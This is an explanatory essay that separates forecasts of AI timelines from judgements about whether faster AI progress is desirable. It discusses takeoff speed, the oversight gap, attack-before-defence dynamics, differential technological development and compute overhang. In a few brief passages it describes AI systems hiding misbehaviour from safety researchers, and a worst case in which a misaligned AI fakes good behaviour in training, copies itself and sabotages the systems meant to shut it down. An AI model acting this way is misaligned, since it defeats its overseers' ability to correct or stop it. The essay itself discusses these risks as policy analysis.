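# Whether fast progress towards advanced AI is desirable, as distinct from whether it is expected

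## The difference between expecting fast progress and wanting it

Predicting when artificial intelligence (AI) will outdo people at most intellectual work is different from judging whether the world would be better off if that happened sooner or later. People's predictions are a poor guide to their preferences. Many researchers who expect the change within a few years would like to postpone it, and some of the people most eager to speed it up have thought it was decades away.

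A forecast states how likely something is. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has expressed no opinion on whether rain is desirable. A timeline is the expected time until AI reaches a stated level of ability, so a "short" timeline means early arrival. The level needs to be stated because people who give a date may have different events in mind. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) lists six in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including the first system with some particular ability, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and everyone's death. The two most common levels are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of it. Even these terms are imprecise. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making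 sense of AI*, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety mentions a colleague who knew of at least five ways to make "human-level AGI" precise enough to forecast.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In principle, it is independent of the timeline: AGI could arrive in 2028 and take twenty years to become superintelligence, or arrive in 2050 and take twenty weeks. Most accounts of a fast takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI to build better AI, which then builds even better AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) warned against conflating timelines with takeoff. He was discussing a November 2026 report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, on how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. The report moved him strongly towards shorter timelines, but only moderately towards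 expecting runaway progress once AI does all the research.

Three more terms are useful in judging whether fast progress is desirable. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend; the podcast host Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, describes the aim as a superintelligence that "actually does what we ask the way we mean it". Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Preparation time is the time available for safety research, defences, laws and institutions before a given AI ability arrives. Advocates of delay mostly want more preparation time, through either a pause (a temporary halt to improving the most capable models) or pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it). Advocates of speed point to the harm from waiting, such as deaths from diseases that advanced AI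 might have cured.

### Faster than what?

Forecasting AI progress requires considering only one course of events, but someone who complains that it is too fast is comparing two, though often naming only one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), for example, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably overtake human AI researchers in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Such a forecast has the form P(T ≤ t | a), the probability that the date T when an ability arrives is no later than t if developers and governments follow course a. Judging whether speed is desirable also requires an alternative course b and an estimate of E[V | a] − E[V | b], where V is how good the outcome is and E is its average over the ways things might go.

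The forecast informs that comparison but cannot replace it. It matters a good deal whether course a leaves one year for preparation or twenty, but even someone certain that AGI will arrive in 2027 on course a cannot judge whether b would be better without knowing what b is. It might be a six-month halt at one company, a treaty among the major powers, or a subsidy that brings the date forward. A person can sensibly favour the treaty and oppose the lone halt, so wanting "slower AI" leaves most of the question open. The *Hurdles* essay raises the same problem about whether AI "will go well", since the answer depends on whether one compares the result with the best that humanity could have achieved or with extinction.

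In practice, most people take the present pace of progress as their baseline, and that pace has changed. One measure of it is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed for METR the losses that OpenAI had published for its models since 2022, all measured on the same unseen sample of the company's own code. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

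That does not mean AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Loss does not capture the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's chart, despite the nearly three years between them. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training after pretraining. The flat stretch therefore understates how fast AI was improving before 2026, which makes the bend look sharper than it should. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the bend appeared because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. METR's estimate for Anthropic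 is probably the better guide to overall speed, and it does not depend on anything specific to OpenAI. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Lifland and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised their forecast dates on 10 November 2026, largely because of that estimate. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 at 35–65%. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Less than three months earlier, the probability of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one the group now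 infers was under 4% in even the most aggressive of its own models, which suggests that such forecasts can change a lot in a short time.

Whether people want AI to slow down also depends on how fast it is moving. Because progress has sped up, someone who thought the pace in 2024 was about right could want a slowdown now without having changed their mind about how fast AI should advance.

### Who expects what, and who wants what

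People can expect fast or slow progress, and can want it to be faster or slower than developers' current course, which gives four possible positions. The best documented at the end of 2026 is to expect fast progress and want it slower. In the post where it moved its dates forward, the AI Futures Project also called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or pace development. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow. He argued that they should stop improving their training algorithms for now. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he admits his view is not widely held. Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress and writes that "We need more time."

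In 2025, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, wanted fast progress but expected slow progress. Tamay Besiroglu told the New York Times that he wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’*. Yet according to the notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, Besiroglu and his co-founder Ege Erdil had timelines of 2045 or later. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put his median for the full automation of remote work at about 20 years. He added that most people in the world would consider even that aggressive, so his forecast is slow only in relative terms. The founders' wish is consistent with their forecast. The podcast notes also record that they thought an intelligence explosion implausible and the whole "alignment"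 framing wrong, and people who expect neither a runaway takeoff nor an alignment problem have much less to fear from hurrying.

It is harder to find anyone today who clearly believes that progress will be fast and should be faster. The best-known candidate is OpenAI's Sam Altman, as of early 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all predicted AGI within five years, and that Altman was aiming for superintelligence and a "glorious future". He was enthusiastic about the outcome, but this is not quite a statement that the existing pace was too slow. By November 2026, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Altman was hoping that AI companies could agree on common limits.

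The smallest group seems to be people who expect slow progress and campaign to make it slower still. Erdil reports that the economist William Nordhaus believed AI might take more than 100 years to surpass people across the board, and someone with that timeline has little reason to try to lengthen it. Sceptics about AI are easy to mistake for members of this group. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the term names any coherent set of technologies, existing or near. That is a reason to reject talk of "AI progress", fast or slow, but it doesn't imply a wish for delay.

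### How the two questions get confused

The most obvious confusion is to assume that forecasters hope for what they predict. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within about two years, explicitly said that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation". Readers can also wrongly assume that anyone who studies the arrival of powerful AI must be worried about it. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to examine what drives AI and forecast its effects on the economy and society. When he announced that he was leaving to start Mechanize, Fortune reported, Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US replied, "You are a traitor". The accusation implies that he had been on her side. Elmore may have had other grounds for thinking that he shared her aims, but forecasting the effects of AI did not by itself commit him to holding it back.

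People's hopes and fears can also shift their forecasts. Erdil observed in April 2025 that industry insiders typically expect far faster progress than outsiders do. He contrasted Nordhaus's timeline of a century with the view of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thought AI might surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" in two to three years. An executive raising money to build such a system has an obvious interest in believing that it is close. But he also sees unreleased models, so the gap could reflect better information as easily as wishful thinking, and events in 2026 have fit the insiders' forecasts better. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue more broadly, in *Making AI Inevitable*, that the prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as subjective, philosophical disagreements about technological change. If so, disputes over dates would largely reflect differences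 in world-view.

That seems too strong for forecasts that change with the evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that the group had promised to update "in both directions", and reported that one member's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Fear might still explain why people who dread the early arrival of advanced AI expect it, but hope cannot explain why the founders of Mechanize expected it to arrive late when they wanted it soon.

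Another way to avoid asking whether fast progress is desirable is to argue that the outcome is inevitable. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make this argument at length in *The future of AI is already written*. They say that inventions come when their prerequisites are in place, regardless of who is working on them. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and rival designs for the telephone reached the US patent office on the same day in 1876. They argue that societies restrain a technology only when it has close substitutes, as nuclear power does, or when its benefits are decades away, as with human cloning, and that neither is true of AI that replaces human labour. They conclude that somebody will build it, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

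If this is right, the technology will come, but its date remains open. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay may be possible, and their choice between hastening and waiting would make no sense otherwise. If the date can change, someone still has to say whether it should be earlier or later. The cases of simultaneous invention are little help here, because they show only that one inventor's abstaining would have made little difference and are not evidence about a slowdown that every developer joined. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago disputes the premise itself. He rejects total technological determinism and holds that societies can choose which technologies to advance first. Whether or not he is right, it does not follow from the premise that faster progress is desirable.

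Besides arguing that full automation is inevitable, Barnett and colleagues argue separately that it is desirable, because it would bring vast abundance and medical cures that could lengthen billions of lives. This second argument would have force even if automation were not inevitable. But its comparison with delay is incomplete, because the only motive for delay they consider is the wish to keep human labour relevant, and they never weigh the value of having more time to prepare.

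Finally, publishing a forecast can change what people do, because forecasts about AI reach the people who build, fund and regulate it. The *Hurdles* essay describes a "prevention paradox" in which forecasters report a high risk, others act to reduce it, and the original number then looks mistaken. Asking forecasters for the risk if nobody acts avoids this, but nobody can score their answer once somebody has acted. The forecasts from Christiano and the AI Futures Project are both conditional in a similar way. If the companies slow down in 2027 and no superhuman researcher appears, it will be very hard to tell whether the forecasters were right.

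The effect can also be the opposite of what the forecaster wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky spent years warning that superintelligence could destroy humanity. In a February 2023 post reproduced in the *Hurdles* essay, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind find funding when few took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. *Hurdles* acknowledges that Altman may have meant this to hurt, and it is one executive's recollection, though he was well placed to know why OpenAI began. If he is right, some people who heard that superintelligence was possible and dangerous responded mainly to the claim that it was possible. A forecaster who wants slower progress then has a reason to think hard about what to publish and to whom, but no reason to report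 a different forecast.

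## How the speed of progress could change the outcome

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that speed matters because technology can accelerate while the people and institutions that have to deal with it do not. If every historical process ran ten times as fast, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner. Whether fast progress is good or bad therefore depends largely on what fails to keep up.

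To show the effect, they imagine all the science, technology and politics of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In that decade, the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier decision. The effect would be the same if technology kept its historical pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

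MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably cause an acceleration of this size, a "century in a decade", starting soon after AI's total research effort matches humanity's. They use a standard model of economic growth in which technology improves at a steady rate of λr/β a year. Here r is the growth rate of research effort, λ reflects how much researchers duplicate one another's work, and β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and research effort growing by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year. If AI made research effort grow fivefold every year, the model would give more than 300 years of progress in ten years. They claim only that a century is likely, because laboratories and experiments would not multiply as fast as AI researchers.

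They argue only that human decisions would struggle to keep up with this acceleration, not that it would be worse than ordinary progress. They also expect mathematics and computer science to advance rapidly, while fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development, would gain less.

### Safety research and oversight

If AI advances quickly, research on making it safe may not keep up. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the danger with a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a capability frontier, the most capable system it has built so far, and a safety range, the most capable system it could build safely. When the frontier overtakes the range, the developer needs to stop, but a developer in a race may be unable or unwilling to. Tests for dangerous abilities, which make up much of safety research, then achieve little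 because nobody acts on the results.

If AI develops twice as fast, a model that would have been the best available for a year is the best for only six months. Researchers then have half as long to study it, or to use it for safety research, before a more capable model replaces it. This happens with every generation of models, so less safety work is finished by the time any given ability arrives.

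This assumes that safety research does not speed up too. If AI makes capabilities research c times as fast and safety research s times as fast, the safety work done at each level of capability changes by a factor of s/c, so it stays the same if both double in speed. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that safety research may be harder to accelerate because its progress is harder to measure than progress in capabilities, particularly if AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour. That would put the factor below one, but they treat the question as open and propose that companies compare how much AI helps their safety teams with how much it helps everyone else.

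Automated researchers can also produce more code and experiments than people can review. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much checking AI development needs and how much it gets. Staff who no longer write the code lose the detailed knowledge they would need to spot errors in it. If each new model is a bigger jump than the last, a wrong decision also does more harm.

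Other effects can narrow the oversight gap. AI systems leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which would be unacceptable with human employees. Automating routine work could also free researchers to do more checking, although, according to the paper, they might spend the time on capabilities instead. But these remedies all require a company to choose to spend money or time on oversight, whereas the gap can widen without any such decision. A company in a hurry will therefore probably have less oversight than it needs.

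### Attack before defence

An attacker can use a new ability as soon as it is available, but a defender often has to install something in thousands of places first. This is clearest in software. When the developers of an open-source program repair a flaw, attackers can see from the repair where the flaw was. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that AI could help attackers build a working attack before most users have the repaired version. Defenders have AI too, but old code and slow-moving organisations limit how much it helps them, and a better model does not speed up the installation of updates in an understaffed IT department.

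The delay could be longer for physical defences. AI could make it easier and cheaper to engineer a pathogen. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest protecting against this with stockpiles of protective equipment, systems for tracking new pathogens, and lamps that disinfect indoor air with far-ultraviolet light. Even if AI designed all of these overnight, people would still have to manufacture them and fit the lamps in buildings. For some weapons, an affordable defence may not exist. Drone swarms, for example, are currently much cheaper to build than to stop, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one large aircraft hangar could hold a lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth.

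Faster progress could also help defenders if it brought defensive abilities before offensive ones. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that predicts when and how people might attempt a biological or chemical attack. If such forecasting is easier to automate than weapons design, speeding up AI research would leave the world better defended at each level of danger. They also mention the argument that a dangerous technology can produce a stable peace through deterrence. Some scholars believe nuclear weapons have done this, while others disagree. Deterrence is less reassuring for engineered pathogens, since a small group that does not fear retaliation could use one.

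The same AI ability often helps both attackers and defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) points out that a system that can probe a network for weaknesses can help the network's owner fix them and an intruder exploit them. The paper is about giving defenders preferential access to such systems. This head start is useful only if it lasts long enough for defenders to act, and it shrinks if other developers or makers of freely downloadable models progress quickly.

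### Institutions, power and mistakes

Laws, courts and retraining depend on people, who do not work faster when AI progress speeds up. For example, AI might take over most of the work in an occupation within a year, while retraining takes two years and the legislature needs three to decide what support to offer. Chan and colleagues think faster progress could displace workers before they can adapt, and could push governments into hasty rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that good legislation in a democracy depends on public deliberation, which requires time and openness. Companies and countries in a race, however, have reason to be secretive.

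Some institutional delays are avoidable. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to give 15 days' public notice. A government that expected AI to move quickly could change rules like this in advance. Slow institutions also may not use extra time well, so delay helps most when people already know what they want to do with it. If each advance in AI is modest, people may never agree that anything serious is happening, whereas rapid progress could shock a government into reforms it would otherwise keep postponing.

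Fast progress may also let a few people gain power before there are checks on them. A ruler today depends on soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order or change sides. AI that could do their jobs and always obeyed would remove that restraint. Similarly, an AI company that replaced most of its human researchers with AI would have fewer people who could object to a dangerous decision. If AI can replace these people before there are laws and technical safeguards against using it to gain unchecked power, whoever controls the AI may be able to prevent anyone from adding them later.

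A small economic lead could become a very large one in the same period. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, two economies grow at an ever-increasing rate, with size e^(t²), and one is a unit of time ahead of the other. When the trailing economy is at t = 1, the leader's is about 20 times as large, and when it is at t = 2, the leader's is about 150 times as large. The ratio rises because growth keeps accelerating. With ordinary exponential growth, e^t, it would stay at about 2.7. A slowdown could also concentrate power if enforcing it gave a few governments or companies control over who may build AI.

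Finally, fast progress leaves less time to find and fix mistakes. When customers find a fault in an ordinary product, the maker can recall it, and developers have mostly been able to treat AI models the same way. But if a flaw in a model takes a year to find and understand, and a more capable successor trained by the same method appears every six months, two more generations will have inherited the flaw by then. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the worst case, in which a misaligned AI fakes good behaviour during training and, by the time anyone notices, has copied itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down.

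Extra time is of limited use against a failure that causes extinction. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that such risks differ from others partly because trial and error doesn't work against them, since nobody can learn from an extinction. Slower progress allows people to learn only if smaller failures come first and they recognise them as warnings.

### Problems that cannot wait for superintelligence

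One argument is that only alignment needs preparation time, because people could ask an aligned superintelligence to deal with all other problems, including weapons and unemployment, and those problems would no longer matter if a misaligned one took over. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. They see little point in spending years searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far faster, and they think most preparation for advanced nanotechnology can also wait.

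This argument fails for problems that arrive before superintelligence does. A group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and that group would control any superintelligence that came later. According to the paper, this danger will probably come earlier than an AI takeover, because AI can more easily help people who already have some power than overcome everyone by itself.

Other problems have to be addressed well before they arise. Negotiating a treaty or building an institution can take years, and superintelligence would not necessarily make the negotiators much faster. Terms of office also last for years, so voters and company boards may choose the leaders for the most dangerous period before it begins. And some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could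 each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. They could make that bargain today, but once one of them had superintelligence, it would have no reason to share.

Early decisions will also affect who gets superintelligent advice and whether they can use it. Civil servants in the United States and Britain who work on sensitive matters cannot easily use the best publicly available models, and it may be too late to change the rules once a crisis begins. As part of the remedy, the paper proposes bringing forward AI that improves forecasting, negotiation and policy advice, and argues that having it even a few months earlier could be enormously useful. It also proposes slowing the period of fastest change, in part by starting it sooner so that fewer unused improvements build up in advance. That suggestion makes sense only if early arrival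 and fast takeoff are separate concerns.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion from a list of five possible catastrophes. Alignment would prevent one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI. By itself, it would not prevent the other four: someone misusing an obedient AI, a country starting a war to stop a rival from getting one, rapid disruptions adding up to a social collapse, or people gradually handing over power to AI because their competitors were doing so. Aligned AI could help with all four, but people would still have to agree on what to do.

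### What faster progress could improve

The most common safety argument for speed is that alignment researchers need advanced models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set it out, although they oppose racing. The systems that most need aligning are those at or beyond human level, and findings about weaker systems may not carry over to them. Advanced models can also do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to align more powerful systems. If knowledge of alignment advances only when capabilities do, slowing capabilities also slows alignment, and the world reaches each dangerous ability later but no better prepared.

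Early delay may indeed be wasteful, because a year spent with models too weak to be informative might teach researchers very little about superintelligence. But researchers can need advanced models without needing the next one quickly. Moving at half the speed gives them twice as long with every model, including those capable enough to be useful. If anything, the need for advanced models is a reason to save the delay for the point at which models can contribute a great deal to safety research and people can still control them. It also has little bearing on the social problems, such as agreeing on a treaty, because studying a better model does not solve them.

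Faster progress might also protect people from dangers other than AI. Bostrom argued in 2002 that an early superintelligence would be a good thing, since people could use it to reduce other dangers. For example, it might advise on policy or shorten the period between the invention of dangerous self-replicating machines and the deployment of a defence against them. He acknowledged that superintelligence had its own dangers, but thought humanity would have to face those at some point anyway. Some risks accumulate with time, like the yearly chance of nuclear war, while others come with taking a particular step, like switching on the first superintelligence. Waiting increases the total risk of the first kind, and reduces the second only if people use the time to make the step safer.

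*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) develops this into an economic theory. It gives two reasons why accelerating all technology together may lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. The world spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, and it becomes rich sooner, which makes people willing to give up more for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) expands on the second reason, explaining that faster growth may increase the risk in any one year but still be worthwhile if it means fewer risky years before society spends heavily on protection.

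Whether faster progress is safer depends on how the risk of each step changes with speed. Suppose humanity must run N risky experiments to reach safety and runs x of them a year, so the dangerous period lasts N/x years. If the risk of each experiment doesn't depend on the pace, going faster leaves their total risk unchanged and shortens exposure to existing dangers, so faster is always safer. But hurried experiments may be riskier. If existing dangers add a risk of b each year and the experiments add ax², the total over the whole period is roughly N(b/x + ax). Going faster shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, and the total is lowest when x = √(b/a). Stopping completely is never safest if there is any existing danger, but a world moving faster than √(b/a) would be safer if it slowed down.

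In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter post, quotes their passage on hurried experiments but still draws the lesson that "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." Speeding up reduces risk only when growth is below the safest rate, and the theory does not establish whether AI development is below or above it. The theory also concerns technology as a whole, whereas speeding up AI alone brings its dangers forward without necessarily bringing forward the wealth, institutions and other technologies that are supposed to contain them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an AI-driven burst of technology to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly for many years.

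The simplest argument for speed is that benefits such as medical cures come sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord examines the general form of this argument in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagines moving every kind of progress forward by a year and asks what humanity gains over its whole history. If humanity will end on a fixed date, say because of an asteroid, it swaps a year at today's quality of life for an extra year at the final and presumably much higher quality. But if progress itself causes the end, perhaps through an invention that destroys everyone, then the end also comes a year earlier. In that case, humanity goes through the same stages as before with one year missing. If q(t) is the quality of life at time t and T is the original end date, the loss is exactly the first year:

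∫₁ᵀ q(t) dt = ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt − ∫₀¹ q(t) dt

Ord argues that although progress has improved people's lives in the past, this cannot settle whether faster progress is good, because the historical record contains no information about whether progress will eventually bring humanity's end forward. He also doubts that faster progress can be justified as protection against natural extinction, since that risk is small and technology seems to have created larger ones. He does not argue that progress is bad or say which kind of end is more likely.

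*Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a thought experiment in which Paul Christiano replaces the world of 1800 with that of 1900. The following century would be much more pleasant, "but in the long run all of the same things happen", a hundred years sooner. Faster progress would still matter a great deal to the people living in that century, even if it made no lasting difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slow experiments to hold back drug development, so cures may arrive later than enthusiasts hope.

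### The order in which technologies arrive

Many of these arguments concern which of two things comes first, such as an attack or the defence against it. In 2002, Bostrom proposed a policy based on this called "differential technological development", in which people try to delay dangerous technologies and hasten beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, they would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. According to *Differential progress*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, he offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

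Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that even if everything possible will eventually be invented, it also matters when a technology is developed, by whom and in what context. Trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive may therefore not be futile, even if someone will eventually invent everything that is possible, as the founders of Mechanize come close to claiming. Bostrom noticed that scientists often call it futile to cut a dangerous field's funding because others will do the work anyway, but almost never use the same reasoning to refuse an increase.

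The order in which dangerous AI capabilities and defences against them arrive makes a difference. Suppose AI that can help a small group engineer a pandemic arrives at the start of 2028 and adequate defences are ready at the start of 2030, leaving the world exposed for two years. Now suppose developers delay AI by one year.

| What happens | Dangerous ability arrives | Defences ready | Years exposed |
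|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 2028 | 2030 | 2 |
| AI is a year later; work on defences continues as before | 2029 | 2030 | 1 |
| AI is a year later; defences are also a year later | 2029 | 2031 | 2 |
| AI is a year later; defences are two years later | 2029 | 2032 | 3 |

Delaying the new AI by a year helps if the defences are equipment that people can build and install without it. If the defences are delayed too, for instance because the same AI has to design the vaccines, the period of exposure starts and ends a year later but is just as long. Delay can even make things worse if governments see that the danger is further off and cut the budget for defence.

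More generally, let G be the original gap in years, d the length of the delay to AI in years, and f the number of years defences are delayed for each year AI is delayed. The new gap is G − (1 − f)d, or zero if that is negative. Once the gap has closed, further delay does not reduce this danger. Developers could also keep AI on schedule and bring the defences forward by two years, which would close the gap without postponing AI's benefits. That makes differential development attractive to people who disagree about overall speed.

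Bostrom's principle of hastening protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones is harder to apply when one technology serves both attack and defence. He considered developments that help both equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country made them first. AI that finds weaknesses in software nearly fits this description, so choosing who receives it first may be more practical than trying to develop only its defensive uses. Bostrom also placed superintelligence among the technologies to hasten, because it could reduce many other risks. Someone who thinks superintelligence is the main danger can accept the same principle and conclude that it should be delayed.

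The value of f also varies from one problem to another. It is probably close to zero for fitting lamps in buildings, updating old software or negotiating a treaty, where delaying AI by a year gives people nearly a full extra year to do the work. For alignment research, f could be close to one while models are too weak to be informative, and should fall once researchers have a model worth studying for longer.

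## Early arrival and fast takeoff as separate concerns

Preparation time consists of the years before AGI and the months or years between AGI and superintelligence. Early arrival shortens the first period, and a fast takeoff shortens the second. People who expect to do their most useful work in the second period will fear a fast takeoff more than an early arrival. They might even accept an earlier arrival of AGI if that made the takeoff slower.

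Suppose AGI arrives in 2028 in one world and takes twelve years to become superintelligence, while in another it arrives in 2050 and takes six months. The second world has 22 more years before AGI, but during that time researchers are studying systems weaker than the ones they worry about, and legislators are debating dangers that nobody has seen. People in the first world can watch AGI fail in small ways, repair it and pass laws in response, whereas in the second, superintelligence arrives before most legislatures could pass a bill. A small lead also matters more in the second world, because a company six months ahead has superintelligence when its nearest rival has only just reached AGI.

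The opposite preference is reasonable too. If safety depends on theory that takes decades to develop and doesn't require advanced models, the 22 extra years are worth more than a long takeoff.

### Four combinations

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | Little time before AGI, much after it. In 2023, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought this safest. | Little time before or after AGI. Neither side of the debate below prefers this. |
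| **Long timeline** | Much time before and after AGI. This is the best cell if people can simply choose. | Much time before AGI, little after it. One participant in a 2023 forum debate tentatively thought this safest. |

In OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to adapt, and that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. Many at the company, he said, thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". He wrote that an early start would make it easier for developers to coordinate, and would probably slow the takeoff because less unused compute would have built up. The point about coordination was plausible in 2023, when only a handful of mostly Western companies were building the most capable models and the work needed so much compute that it was hard to hide.

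Altman prefers a short timeline with a slow takeoff, even though a long timeline with a slow takeoff would give more time both before and after AGI arrives. Nobody can choose the combination directly, because developers and governments have some control over when AGI arrives and much less over how quickly it improves afterwards. If early arrival makes a slow takeoff more likely, the choice is between having less time before AGI with a lower risk of a fast takeoff and having more time with a higher risk.

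Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 95% with a long timeline and slow takeoff, 90% with a short timeline and slow takeoff, 70% with a long timeline and fast takeoff, and 50% with a short timeline and fast takeoff. Suppose also that a slow takeoff has an 80% chance of following early arrival but only a 40% chance of following late arrival. The overall chances are then:

- Early arrival: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%
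- Late arrival: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%

Early arrival comes out slightly ahead, even though it is worse at each takeoff speed. If the chance of a slow takeoff after late arrival is 50% instead of 40%, late arrival comes out ahead, with 82.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much Altman's conclusion depends on how strongly timing affects takeoff.

The forum post *Are short timelines actually bad?*, a response to Altman from early 2023, tentatively agrees with him that short timelines with a slow takeoff are safest. It still favours slowing AI down at that point, arguing that "Takeoff has already begun" and that models were already good enough for useful safety experiments. Someone could therefore agree with Altman and still want a slowdown once they thought the first part of the preparation time was over.

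One participant prefers a long timeline with a fast takeoff, worrying mainly that nobody will have solved the technical problem of safety in time and that competition will push companies to release unsafe models. A long timeline helps with the technical problem. A slow takeoff does too, because researchers can learn by trial and error, but it also gives companies longer to compete while their models are dangerous. Another participant objects that a slow takeoff would produce visible accidents, which could persuade governments to act and so reduce the pressure to rush. The first participant tentatively doubts that this benefit would outweigh the extra competition.

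Their disagreement is therefore about whether people would use a slow takeoff to become more careful. A decade of dangerous but manageable AI is valuable if it leads to good laws, but much less valuable if companies spend it cutting back on safety to compete with one another.

### The overhang argument

Altman's claim that early arrival favours a slow takeoff depends heavily on overhang, which is unused compute or methods that build up during a delay. What an AI model can do depends on how much compute its developer uses and how good the training methods are. While nobody trains a more capable model, chips can still get cheaper and researchers can still find better methods, so the gap widens between the best model that exists and the best that someone could build. When the delay ends, developers can close that gap quickly and skip the intermediate models from which people would have learned.

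Suppose the compute a company can afford doubles every year, and each year it trains a new model with twice the compute of the last. Over three years, it would train models with two, four and eight times the compute of its current one. If a ban on larger models lasts until the third year, the company can go straight to eight times, and researchers never get to study the two models in between. If methods also become twice as efficient each year, the jump is equivalent to a 64-fold increase in compute.

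The same reasoning suggests that hurrying can sometimes slow the takeoff. *Are short timelines actually bad?* argues that the longer companies wait before investing enormous sums, the larger the overhang could become. Shortening timelines in 2015 may therefore have made the later takeoff more gradual.

But early arrival can leave an overhang too. If a new method had produced AGI in 2023, companies would have been far from spending as much as they could, and could have scaled it up very quickly. As one commenter on the post points out, the overhang argument favours faster progress only when the speed comes from greater spending. Someone who accepts the argument can still want companies to publish fewer of their methods.

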